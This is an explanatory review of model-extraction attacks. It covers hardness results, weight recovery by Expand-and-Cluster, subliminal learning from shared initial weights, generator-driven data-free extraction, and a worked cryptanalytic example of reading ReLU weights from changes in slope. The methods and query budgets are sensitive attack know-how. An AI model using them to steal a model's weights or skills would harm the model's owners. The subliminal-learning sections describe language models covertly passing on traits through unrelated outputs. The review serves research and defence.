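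The proof embeds the rounding problem in a network. One hidden layer is enough to compute the rounded answers if the inputs are whole numbers. To handle normally distributed inputs, Chen's team sorted each input into one of $q$ ranges and treated the range as a whole number. A ReLU network's output can't jump at the edge of a range, so they used steep ramps instead, with extra neurons that set the output to zero when an input falls on a ramp. The construction can fail if many inputs fall on ramps at once, but this is extremely rare. Handling normally distributed inputs this way adds only one hidden layer, compared with two in an earlier construction by Daniely and Vardi.

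Chen and colleagues also proved, without relying on cryptography, that an algorithm using only approximate averages over the data needs either more than polynomially many averages or extremely precise ones to learn every two-hidden-layer network. Such algorithms include noisy gradient descent and the method above.

Networks with one hidden layer can also be hard to learn. Chen's team showed this for inputs whose entries are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability (Bernoulli noise with probability 1/2). Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) showed it for normally distributed inputs when each answer contains a small random error, in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. The table summarises the results.

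| Network | Inputs | Answers | Efficient learning | Condition or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Normal | Exact | Possible | Restrictions such as linearly independent weight vectors |
| One hidden layer | Normal | Small normal errors | Impossible for some networks | Approximating the shortest vector in a lattice is hard, even for quantum computers |
| One hidden layer | Random 0s and 1s | Exact | Impossible for some networks | Learning with rounding is hard |
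| Two hidden layers | Normal | Exact | Impossible for some networks | Learning with rounding is hard, even in quasi-polynomial time |

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and its shortest vector is the smallest step between two points. Li and colleagues' result applies when the number of hidden neurons grows faster than $\sqrt{d \log d}$, in which case an efficient learner can't do even slightly better than always guessing the average answer. They left open the case where the errors are exponentially small or absent.

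These results are about worst-case networks. In the proof by Li's team, each network's output rises and falls like a wave along one secret direction in the input space. With 784 inputs, the output would complete about 56 waves within one standard deviation. A learner who doesn't know the direction sees answers that look random. A network trained to read digits presumably behaves nothing like this, so the theorems don't prove that its weights are safe.

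The positive results don't settle the question for Roberts's victim either, because it has three hidden layers. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing theory doesn't yet show how much of a model an attacker can extract under different constraints. Experiments provide better evidence for ordinary trained networks.

### Comparing recovered weights with the true ones

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, recovered weights by training copies larger than the victim. A copy with as many neurons as the victim often gets stuck during training, while one with four times as many has more ways to match the victim's function. If the larger copy matches the function exactly, each of the victim's neurons must appear in it at least once, but it is hard to tell those neurons apart from the spare ones.

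To identify the victim's neurons, the team trained 10 to 20 large copies from different random starting weights. The victim's neurons should appear in every copy, while the spare neurons should differ from copy to copy. The team grouped neurons with similar incoming weights, kept the groups that appeared in many copies, merged each group into a single neuron, and fine-tuned the result. For deeper networks, they repeated the process one layer at a time.

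Martinelli's team first attacked 150 artificial networks with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons. The team designed them to be difficult, with many neurons that responded to parallel boundaries. The queries were pure noise, 30,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random. The attack recovered 118 of the 150 networks almost to the limit of numerical precision, and 111 of those had exactly the right number of neurons. Random queries can therefore recover the weights of networks with a hidden layer, at least very small ones.

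The extra neurons made copies much more likely to succeed. For one victim with four hidden neurons, only 2 of 1,024 copies of the same size learned its function. With the same computing budget, the team trained 128 copies that were eight times as wide, and 72 succeeded. Recovery was hardest when the victim had many neurons relative to its number of inputs.

The method also nearly recovered two deeper artificial networks. It found one neuron too many in a network with two hidden layers, and two too many in a network with three. In both cases the copy's error was under $10^{-10}$, while ordinary training with the correct layer sizes never got below $10^{-2}$. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, which only show that some large networks are infeasible to extract.

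However, these victim networks were unusually well suited to noise. The team scaled their weights so that random inputs gave every layer values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which prevents the activation shift that ruins noise attacks on deep image classifiers. A network trained on photographs may not keep its layer values in that range when given noise.

Martinelli and colleagues also attacked networks trained on real images, but they used natural images as queries. The table shows some results for victims with one hidden layer. The angle comes from the average cosine distance between the true and recovered incoming weights, and 0° is a perfect match.

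| Victim's dataset | Activation function | True neurons | Neurons found ÷ true neurons | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 1.7° |
| MNIST | Sigmoid | 256 | 1.08 | 1.6° |
| Fashion MNIST | Tanh | 64 | 1.11 | 0.6° |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 4.0° |
| CIFAR-10 | Softplus | 64 | 1.06 | 9.6° |

An angle of 1.7° means that the attack found almost the same weights, because the angle between two random directions in 784 dimensions is nearly always within a few degrees of 90°. The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. For the ReLU network, the attack found nearly twice as many neurons as the victim had.

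The query images could come from a different dataset than the victim's. When the team used pictures of clothes to query an MNIST victim with 64 hidden neurons, the typical angle was 1.2°, and the method found about seven neurons too many. They also recovered an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, though the recovered version had four extra neurons in the last layer. Early results on a small convolutional network were also promising.

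The attack takes a lot of computation even for small networks. Each copy of an MNIST network trained for up to 25,000 epochs, and the network with three hidden layers required 50 copies. The networks in these experiments had at most a few hundred hidden neurons, and the researchers said the computation required kept them from trying larger ones. The attacker also needs logits or probabilities, not just labels.

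The team did not try noise queries on the networks trained on real images. Noise might work better than real images for recovering some weights. On MNIST, the method could not recover the weights attached to the corner pixels, because those pixels hardly ever change, and the team excluded them from the analysis. Noise changes every pixel, so the network's answers would at least depend on those weights.

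For other weights, noise could do worse. Many of the victim's neurons may be always on or always off when the input is noise, and a neuron that never switches gives the attacker little information about its weights. Attackers who choose their queries can search for the points where neurons switch, but attackers who use noise can only find them by chance. Running *Expand-and-Cluster* on the same MNIST victims with Bernoulli or Ising noise would show which effect is stronger.

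## What changes if the copy starts from the victim's initial weights?

An attacker who knows the victim's initial weights needs to recover only the changes made during training. The copy's neurons also start in the same order and at the same scale as the victim's, which removes most of the ambiguity in matching them up. In small networks, starting from the same weights lets a copy learn the victim's task from noise queries without access to the outputs that perform the task.

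### Learning digits from three unused outputs

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this effect *subliminal learning*, in a paper of the same name. Their main experiments used language models. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second instance of the same model on those numbers. The second model then preferred owls too.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the victim was a digit classifier with the usual ten class outputs and three extra outputs that its training ignored. A copy with the same random starting weights was trained to match only the extra outputs. It then classified over 50% of MNIST test digits correctly.

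In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They trained the victim on 50,000 digits, then trained the copy for five epochs on 60,000 images of uniform noise to match the victim's softmax over the three extra outputs alone. The copy's accuracy on real digits averaged 55.28% and ranged from 26.31% to 76.04% across runs.

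The extra outputs contain information about digits because they share the hidden layers with the class outputs. The victim's training never adjusts the weights leading into the extra outputs, so those outputs change only when the hidden layers change. Training the copy to match them pushes its hidden layers towards the victim's. This training doesn't change the random starting weights of the copy's class outputs. But the victim's class outputs started from the same weights, so the victim's hidden layers developed to suit those weights.

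The three probabilities give the copy only two independent numbers per image, or 120,000 in all, to fit 270,093 parameters. That is 0.44 per parameter, about a tenth of what Roberts's attacker had, so the shared initial weights have to make up for the missing information.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the controls on a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 20 extra outputs. The victim was 96.4% accurate.

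| Copy's starting weights | What training could change | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Same as victim's | Everything | 75.16% |
| Same as victim's | Hidden layer only | 73.11% |
| Same as victim's | Weights into the extra outputs only | 8.37% |
| Same as victim's | Nothing | 8.37% |
| Different | Everything | 9.52% |

With different starting weights, the copy did no better than guessing, even though it had the victim's architecture. The two scores of 8.37% must be identical because the class outputs don't depend on the weights into the extra outputs.

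Li and colleagues also varied the number of extra outputs. The copies' accuracy rose sharply between one and ten extra outputs, then levelled off, with the best copies reaching only about 83%.

Noise also worked better than real MNIST images in this experiment, the reverse of the usual ranking. Li and colleagues suggest that noise activates the hidden layer in more varied ways than digits do. A shallow, fully connected network avoids most of the activation shift that makes noise fail on deep classifiers, so noise may not outperform real images on those.

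### Why the first step points towards the victim

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + d$ the victim's trained weights, so that $d$ is the change the attacker wants to find. Let $h(\theta)$ be the list of all matched outputs on all the noise images. The Jacobian $J$ contains the slope of each of those outputs with respect to each weight, measured at $\theta_0$. If $d$ is small, then

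$$h(\theta_0 + d) \approx h(\theta_0) + Jd.$$

Suppose the copy minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the victim's. The gradient of this loss at the start is

$$J^\top\big(h(\theta_0) - h(\theta_0 + d)\big) \approx -J^\top J d,$$

so a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the copy's weights by $s = \eta J^\top J d$. The inner product of this step with $d$ is

$$d \cdot s = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

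The copy's first step therefore can't point away from the victim. At worst, the product is zero, which happens when the change $d$ has no first-order effect on the matched outputs. The derivation doesn't depend on the task being digit recognition or on what the outputs are used for. The same conclusion holds if the copy matches softmax outputs with a cross-entropy loss.

A network with two weights shows how weak this guarantee can be. Suppose training changed the victim's weights by $d = (3, 1)$, and one noise query has slopes $J = (1, -1)$. Then $Jd = 2$ and the copy's step is proportional to $(2, -2)$. The inner product with $d$ is positive (4), but the second weight moves the wrong way. More queries help if their slopes differ. For example, adding a query with slopes $(1, 1)$ changes the step to $(6, 2)$, which points in the same direction as $d$.

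Moving towards the victim's weights doesn't automatically make the copy better at reading digits. For that, the argument needs another assumption, that the victim's own training was a single small gradient step on its digit loss $L$. Then $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_0)$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$, and the copy's step changes its digit loss by about

$$\nabla L(\theta_0) \cdot s = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

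If the copy starts from other weights $\phi_0$, the difference it tries to remove is approximately

$$\big[h(\theta_0) - h(\phi_0)\big] + Jd.$$

The bracket compares two untrained random networks, so it contains no information about digits, and it will often be much larger than $Jd$. The copy's slopes also differ from $J$, so nothing aligns its first step with $d$.

Even with a shared start, the proof covers only the first step. The slopes change as the copy moves, so later steps could point in a different direction. A fully trained victim may also be too far from $\theta_0$ for the linear approximation to hold. Two directions can have a positive inner product and still be almost perpendicular, so the result doesn't imply that the copy ever reaches the victim's weights.

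### What happens over many steps

Blank and colleagues report that Cloud's team saw the effect after a single step of plain gradient descent. Practical training takes many more steps, so Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the loss on the extra outputs, which the copy was following, with the gradient of its loss on real digits throughout its roughly 300 training steps.

The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6°. Two random directions in a space of 270,093 dimensions typically have a cosine of around ±0.002, so the alignment was small but too consistent to be chance.

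To test whether the alignment mattered, the researchers removed it. Whenever an update would have lowered the digit loss, they subtracted the part that would have lowered it. The copy's accuracy on digits fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, though it matched the extra outputs just as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small alignment causes the learning. The result also shows that many different sets of weights can reproduce the extra outputs on noise, and that most of the copy's skill depends on which set training reaches.

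*Liminal training*, a proposed safeguard, penalises the copy for moving its outputs away from their starting values, heavily at first and then less and less. It did little to stop the effect, lowering accuracy only to 48.97%. The safeguard is meant for developers who want to keep unwanted traits out of their models, and a thief would have no reason to use it.

### How much of the change can noise reveal?

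Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, estimated how much of $d$ the extra outputs reveal. They calculated the smallest change in weights that would have the same first-order effect on those outputs as the true change:

$$\hat d = J^\top (JJ^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} J d,$$

where $\lambda$ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. Their victim had 128 hidden neurons, six extra outputs and 102,544 parameters. With 102,400 noise images, $\hat d$ was 96.7% as long as $d$. Along the direction that mattered most for classifying digits, it captured 93% of the change.

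The first figure is further from full recovery than it sounds. The missing part of $d$ is nearly perpendicular to $\hat d$, so by Pythagoras's theorem it can be about a quarter as long as $d$. Some of the missing part must lie in the weights leading into the class outputs, because those weights don't affect the extra outputs. The calculation also starts from the true $d$, which an attacker doesn't have, and ignores any error in the linear approximation. It therefore measures what the outputs could reveal under ideal conditions, and doesn't show that a copy recovered the weights.

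The copies classified digits almost as accurately as the victim, except in the narrowest networks, where the victim was weak too. Zhang and Chen found the same with simulated quantum neural networks, which encode an image in the state of ten quantum bits and process it with adjustable operations. Those copies reached 95 to 97% of their victims' accuracy.

Raising the victim's learning rate made $d$ longer, and as $d$ grew, the copy's accuracy first rose and then fell. A very short $d$ barely changes the victim's outputs, while a very long one takes the victim out of the region where the slopes at $\theta_0$ are a good approximation. The shared start should therefore help an attacker most when training has changed the victim clearly but not drastically.

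### Does it work in language models?

The explanation seems partly different for language models. Blank and colleagues found that a language model told to love cats behaves much as if someone had added one fixed vector to its internal activations. A copy trained on number sequences that model generates mostly learns a similar vector.

To see whether this also explains the digit experiment, they trained only the copy's biases, which add the same amount to a neuron on every input. Accuracy stayed near 10%, so in this experiment the copy evidently has to change how its neurons respond to different images.

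Experiments with language models also complicate the claim that a shared start is necessary. Blank and colleagues trained several copies on number sequences from a seven-billion-parameter model that had a preference for cats. The copy's preference for cats rose by 65.7 percentage points when it started from the same model, but changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points when it started from a smaller or larger model of the same family.

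In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many more combinations and found weaker transfer between different models. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, that differed in their random initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table counts a run as a success if the copy preferred the target animal more strongly than every control copy did.

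| Victim's and copy's base models | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between language models can occur without shared initial weights, but it is far weaker and less reliable. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came from long training that damaged the copy's general language ability.

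Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the same base model when the copy had access to the victim's probabilities for every possible next word. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the copy can learn the preference more directly. When the researchers used only the ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, almost none of the preference transferred from Pythia-160M to a larger model, but some still transferred between identical models. Shared weights seem to matter most when the visible outputs have little to do with what the attacker wants.

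Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a copy needs to share the victim's accidental internal connections, which differ between models. They added random noise to the weights of two language models and used the same altered weights for the victim and the copy. The change in animal preferences became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in the other. This supports their explanation, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other causes.

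A copy that starts from the victim's initial weights can pick up skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill it could not have learned from its original training text. They then had this victim model extend lists of words and answer general questions, and removed any text containing digits or words from the task's instructions. A copy with the same starting weights learned the skill from the remaining text and the victim's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position.

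The copy explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the victim and 27% for a linear formula fitted to the task's own data. A copy trained on the text without the probabilities learned the answer format but explained none of the variation. Text alone did improve letter counting, a skill the model already partly had. The copy's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the victim.

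These language-model experiments show that unrelated outputs can transmit a learned skill, but they used meaningful prompts rather than noise queries. Li and colleagues did compare prompts made of random English words with medical questions. Answers to the random words raised a copy's preference for cats to 63.1%, compared with 34.3% for answers to the medical questions. But the medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, so their lack of variety may explain the gap.

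### When would an attacker know the starting weights?

An attacker is most likely to have the victim's initial weights when the owner fine-tuned the victim from a public model. Orekondy's victim models all started from public ImageNet weights, and many language services similarly start from public models. An attacker who can guess which public model the owner used can download it and start the copy from the same weights.

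The copy will often share only some of the victim's initial weights. An owner who adapts an image classifier to new classes normally replaces its last layer with one whose random initial weights stay private. In the digit experiments, the copy and the victim shared all their initial weights, including those of the last layer. The attacker could train a new last layer on the victim's class outputs, but the derivation above would no longer apply directly.

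If the owner of a victim trained from scratch published the training code and its random seed, the attacker could regenerate the starting weights. But the victim's weights have probably moved much further from their starting values than a fine-tuned model's, which would make the linear approximation worse.

Partial knowledge of the initial weights may still be useful. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) trained copies to match untrained networks with random weights. The copies developed more useful internal features than the networks they imitated, and how close they started to those networks' weights played a crucial role. The experiment did not test stealing a trained skill, so it offers little evidence of how close an attacker's guess would need to be.

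Ordinary services don't have unused outputs for an attacker to read, so Zhang and Chen tested a more realistic interface, using networks that classified both digits and clothes. They retrained a victim to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a copy from the victim's weights before that retraining, matching only its digit outputs on real digits. With four hidden neurons, the copy acquired about 41% of the confusion, and copies of wider networks acquired less. Copies of two tiny convolutional networks acquired practically none, while a copy of a quantum network acquired 95%. Starting from the victim's earlier weights may therefore reveal little about a conventional classifier's other tasks, though these networks were very small and the queries were not noise.

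An attacker can usually read the victim's outputs for the task itself, which makes starting from the victim's initial weights less valuable. Papamakarios's noise-trained copy reached 91.98% accuracy on MNIST without starting from those weights, well above the 55% and 75% that copies reached from extra outputs.

The shared start could matter more for weight recovery. An attacker who has $\theta_0$ can compute $J$, send noise queries, and solve $Jd \approx h(\theta_0 + d) - h(\theta_0)$ for the unknown weight change $d$, which is a linear problem, like recovering a softmax regression. But noise images produce nearly identical activations in a deep classifier, so their rows in $J$ would be nearly identical too. Thousands of queries might then reveal little more than a few.

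In the subliminal-learning experiments, the researchers controlled both the victim and the copy, so these were not attacks on someone else's model. Krishna's attack on BERT services, where the copies could start from the victim's public base model, is closer to that setting, but it wasn't designed to isolate the effect of shared weights. A direct test would fine-tune a public image classifier on private data, query it with noise through an ordinary interface, and compare copies that start from the same public weights, from another public model, and from random weights. It should measure how much of $d$ each copy recovers, because a lightly fine-tuned victim's weights are already close to the public ones before any queries.

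## What is gained by choosing queries from earlier answers?

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's starting weights can still do better than random noise by using each answer to choose the next query. Like noise, this method needs no real data. On a deep CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised a copy's accuracy from 10% to 88%, and on some small networks it recovered the weights to about nine decimal places. These attacks usually need millions of queries, or more precise outputs than most services return.

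### Training a generator to find disagreements

A query teaches the copy most when the copy and the victim disagree about it. Truong and colleagues built their attack, data-free model extraction, on this idea. A small network called the generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The attacker trains the generator to make images on which the victim $f$ and the copy $\hat f$ give different outputs, and trains the copy to remove those differences:

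$$\min_{\hat f}\,\max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[L\big(f(G(z)),\, \hat f(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ measures the disagreement on one image, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random $z$. Training alternates between one step for the generator and five for the copy. Once the copy has learned from one kind of image, the generator can raise $L$ only by producing another kind.

To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel, which depends on the victim's hidden weights. Truong's team estimated this by querying an image $x$ and then querying it again after a tiny step $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$. With $d$ pixel values and $m$ random directions, the estimate is

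$$\hat\nabla L(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i.$$

Suppose an image has two pixels and the true slopes of $L$, which the attacker can't see, are (1.5, −0.5). A step of 0.001 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the disagreement by 0.0005, so the slope in that direction is 0.5. The estimate is 2 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). It has the wrong sign for the second pixel, but a small step along it still increases the disagreement.

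A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an estimate from one random direction is typically about 89° away from the true slopes. Even so, the copy reached 85% accuracy after 10 million queries with one direction per image, compared with 20 million with ten. Extra directions improve the estimate, but they reduce the share of queries used to train the copy from 71% to 31%. When the researchers reversed the estimate at random half the time, the copy never got above 20% accuracy, so the generator evidently does need some indication of direction, even if only a rough one.

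The SVHN copy reached 95.2% accuracy after 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the victim. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.1% after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million, compared with 95.5% for the victim. In the same team's control test, random noise queries gave 84.1% on SVHN and 10.0% on CIFAR-10.

Some of this gain comes from the loss rather than the choice of queries, because the noise copies were trained with a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When Truong's team used that loss in the generator attack, accuracy fell to 76.7% on CIFAR-10 and 84.7% on SVHN. The SVHN figure is almost the same as for noise. They argue that this loss gives the generator very small gradients once the copy is close to the victim. The result doesn't show whether noise would also do better on SVHN with the generator attack's usual loss. On CIFAR-10, the generator's advantage is too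 large for the difference in loss to explain.

The generated images looked nothing like the CIFAR-10 training images. This seems to conflict with the team's earlier conclusion that queries for complex tasks must resemble the victim's training data. Apparently, an image can be useful if it makes the victim's answers vary, regardless of how it looks to a person.

### A second copy in place of the estimate

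Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, removed the need to estimate slopes. They trained two copies and had the generator look for images on which the copies disagreed with each other. The attacker owns both copies and can compute their slopes exactly, without extra queries. The method relies on the triangle inequality:

$$\lVert \hat f_1(x) - \hat f_2(x)\rVert \le \lVert \hat f_1(x) - f(x)\rVert + \lVert \hat f_2(x) - f(x)\rVert$$

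If the copies' outputs are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the victim's. But the copies can also agree when both are wrong, so the generator isn't trained to produce images on which they make the same mistake.

The second copy helps most when the victim returns only labels, because a tiny step in pixel space rarely changes a label and Truong's slope estimate is almost always zero. The table gives the copies' accuracy after 2 million queries on SVHN and 20 million on the other two tasks. The victims were 96.2%, 95.5% and 78.0% accurate. Beetham's team made the label-only version of Truong's attack used in this comparison.

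| Attack | Victim returns | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Softmax output | 95.33% | 88.10% | 26.46% |
| Beetham and colleagues | Softmax output | 95.72% | 91.34% | 45.32% |
| Truong and colleagues, adapted | Label only | 93.87% | 68.40% | 6.91% |
| Beetham and colleagues | Label only | 95.43% | 78.72% | 9.77% |

The attacker doesn't need to know the number of classes. Beetham's team added an output to the copy whenever a new label appeared, and the copy still reached 74.95% on CIFAR-10 from labels alone. With a hundred classes, however, both attacks nearly failed when they had only labels. Beetham's team points out that nothing in their objective makes the generator cover all the classes. Noise queries have the same problem with class balance.

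### Knowing when to stop

The copy's accuracy can swing widely during these attacks because the generator keeps changing the kind of image it makes. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) shows this for DisGUIDE, an earlier label-only attack. Its CIFAR-10 copy was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real test images can't tell when to stop.

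Their own method, MetaDFME, slows the generator down. In each round, the attacker makes a temporary version of the generator and trains it for two steps towards images that are balanced across classes and split the copies' predictions. The temporary version makes the queries. The permanent generator, with weights $\theta$, then moves only part of the way towards the temporary weights $\hat\theta$:

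$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\hat\theta - \theta)$$

With 10 million label-only queries, MetaDFME's copies reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.82% and 50.21% for DisGUIDE. The difference was larger early on, so an attacker who stops early gains most from using MetaDFME. In the second quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack, MetaDFME averaged 76.37% and DisGUIDE 61.20%.

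When Nguyen's team reran Truong's attack on CIFAR-10, it reached only 59.09% after 30 million queries, about 31 points below the original result. Part of the reason may be that the generator produces pixel values between −1 and 1, and Nguyen's team chose not to rescale the victim's inputs to match, since an attacker would rarely know the right range. Truong's team had similar trouble with MAZE, the attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, and got only 45.6% on CIFAR-10. Results from these attacks seem to depend heavily on set-up details that an outsider could not check.

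### Are the first noise queries wasted?

*DiMEx* replaces the untrained generator with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator already trained to make realistic pictures. This is meant to avoid the cold start, in which an untrained generator wastes its first queries on noise. The attack searches Stable Diffusion's internal codes for images on which the victim's class predictions are as uncertain as possible, then queries the victim with slight variations of each image.

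The table shows how often the copy agreed with a victim that returned only labels, after different numbers of queries.

| Victim's task | Attack | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | *DiMEx* | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| SVHN | Truong and colleagues | 35.6% | 75.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | *DiMEx* | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Truong and colleagues | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |
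| CIFAR-100 | *DiMEx* | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Truong and colleagues | 5.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% |

The head start did not last on the two easier tasks, where the older attack was ahead once 100,000 queries had been made. The absolute figures are hard to reconcile with other work. Beetham's label-only version of the older attack needed 20 million queries to reach 68.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but here it reaches 85.2% agreement with 100,000. The victim models in this table started from ImageNet weights. If the copies did too, that would explain much of the difference.

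The claim that noise is wasted is harder to assess, because *DiMEx* lists random noise among its baselines but gives no figures for it. Experiments with noise alone show that the claim is too broad. Vo's team used 20,000 uniform noise images and their labels to train a copy of an MNIST victim that reached 96.54% accuracy. A copy made with Nguyen's trained generator reached only 90.26% after 1.2 million queries to a similar network, although that victim was only 95.06% accurate. Noise also worked fairly well on the deep SVHN victim, but the claim does fit deep CIFAR-10 victims.

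Truong's generator enlarges a small grid of values by interpolation, so even before training, its neighbouring pixels are probably correlated, as in Ising noise, rather than independent, as in plain static. An attacker worried about a cold start could also begin with hierarchical noise, which brought Vo's label-only copy of a CIFAR-10 victim to about 73% without a generator or a diffusion model.

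One disadvantage of adaptive queries is that they form a pattern the model's owner can detect. *DiMEx* also proposes a defence that checks whether an account's successive queries keep moving the victim's internal features in the same direction. Combined with a comparison against several smaller models, this check cut the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 21.6% and lowered accuracy for honest users by 1.4 points. Independent noise images would not show this drift, though an owner has other ways to spot them.

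### Queries made from class names

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model more simply. They prompted it with "a photo of a" followed by each class name and used that name as the image's label. The copy could therefore start training before the attacker sent any queries.

That copy was already 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10. The victim's labels for 5,000 images raised its accuracy to about 81.5%, and 200,000 queries raised it to 87.86%. The victim's own accuracy was roughly 93%. Generator attacks that started from scratch were still between 10% and 13% accurate after 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-100, the copy's accuracy rose from 45.5% before any queries to 60.51% after 150,000.

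Most of the copy's performance on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the diffusion model rather than the victim. The attacker also fixed the prompts in advance, so the savings didn't come from adapting to earlier answers. This approach suits an attacker who wants a working classifier for everyday objects. It should help less when a public image generator can't produce suitable images from the class names.

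### Reading weights from a change of slope

An attacker who wants the weights needs a different kind of query. As the input to a ReLU network moves in a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off. The rate then changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) bases an attack on this. The attack draws on differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form.

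Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons:

$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 0.4) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.3)$$

The attacker knows its architecture but none of these numbers. Holding $x_2$ at 0.4, the attacker sends four queries:

| $x_1$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The slope is 3 between the first two points and 7 between the last two, so at least one neuron switched between the two pairs. The line through the first pair is $3x_1 + 0.3$, and the line through the second is $7x_1 - 1.3$. They meet at $x_1 = 0.4$, where both give 1.5. A fifth query at (0.4, 0.4) returns 1.5 as predicted, which suggests that only one neuron switched. If several had, the prediction would normally be wrong, and the attacker would search a shorter interval.

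The attacker then measures the slope for each input just to the left and just to the right of this switching point:

| Slope with respect to | Just left | Just right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The second neuron is on at both places, so its contribution cancels in the last column. The changes are the first neuron's incoming weights, 2 and −1, multiplied by its outgoing weight of 2. The attacker can't separate the two factors but learns that the incoming weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.5. The neuron's value is zero at (0.4, 0.4), so the bias on the same scale must be −(0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2. The true values, 2, −1 and −0.4, are twice as large, but the scale makes no difference to the function.

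The sign does matter, because a neuron with weights −1 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.2 would switch at the same place but be active on the other side. To determine the sign, the attacker first recovers the other neuron's weights in the same way and finds that their ratio is 1 to 1. Raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ by the same amount therefore leaves that neuron unchanged. Such a change, to (0.5, 0.3), raises the output from 1.5 to 2.1, while the opposite change, to (0.3, 0.5), leaves it at 1.5. The first neuron is therefore active on the side with larger $x_1$, and its weights are 1 and −0.5. Once both hidden neurons are known, the attacker can find the outgoing weights by solving a few linear equations.

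### Why noise misses the switching points

Carlini's team started their attack from random inputs, searching along random lines for points where a neuron switches on or off. The attack then needs queries extremely close together, which independent noise images don't provide. Two static images whose pixels are each equally likely to be black or white differ in about 392 of their 784 pixels. If each of 128 hidden neurons is on for half of such images, about 64 neurons switch between one image and the next. The difference between the two answers mixes the effects of all those neurons and pixels, so no single weight can be read from it.

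Choosing queries from earlier answers lets an attacker bring a neuron's value close to zero with far fewer queries than random noise would take. Suppose the neuron's value on noise follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker needs it within a millionth of zero. Only about one noise image in 1.25 million comes that close. An attacker who repeatedly halves the interval between two images gets there in about 20 steps, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. A noise image that close to zero would also be useless alone, since measuring the slopes requires neighbouring queries a tiny step away in every pixel.

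An attacker can still recover weights by training a network on the answers to noise queries, as Martinelli's team showed for networks with up to eight hidden neurons, but then has to search for weights that fit all the answers at once. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) cites Blum and Rivest's result that even deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a fixed list of inputs and answers is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in the worst case. The result doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses the inputs.

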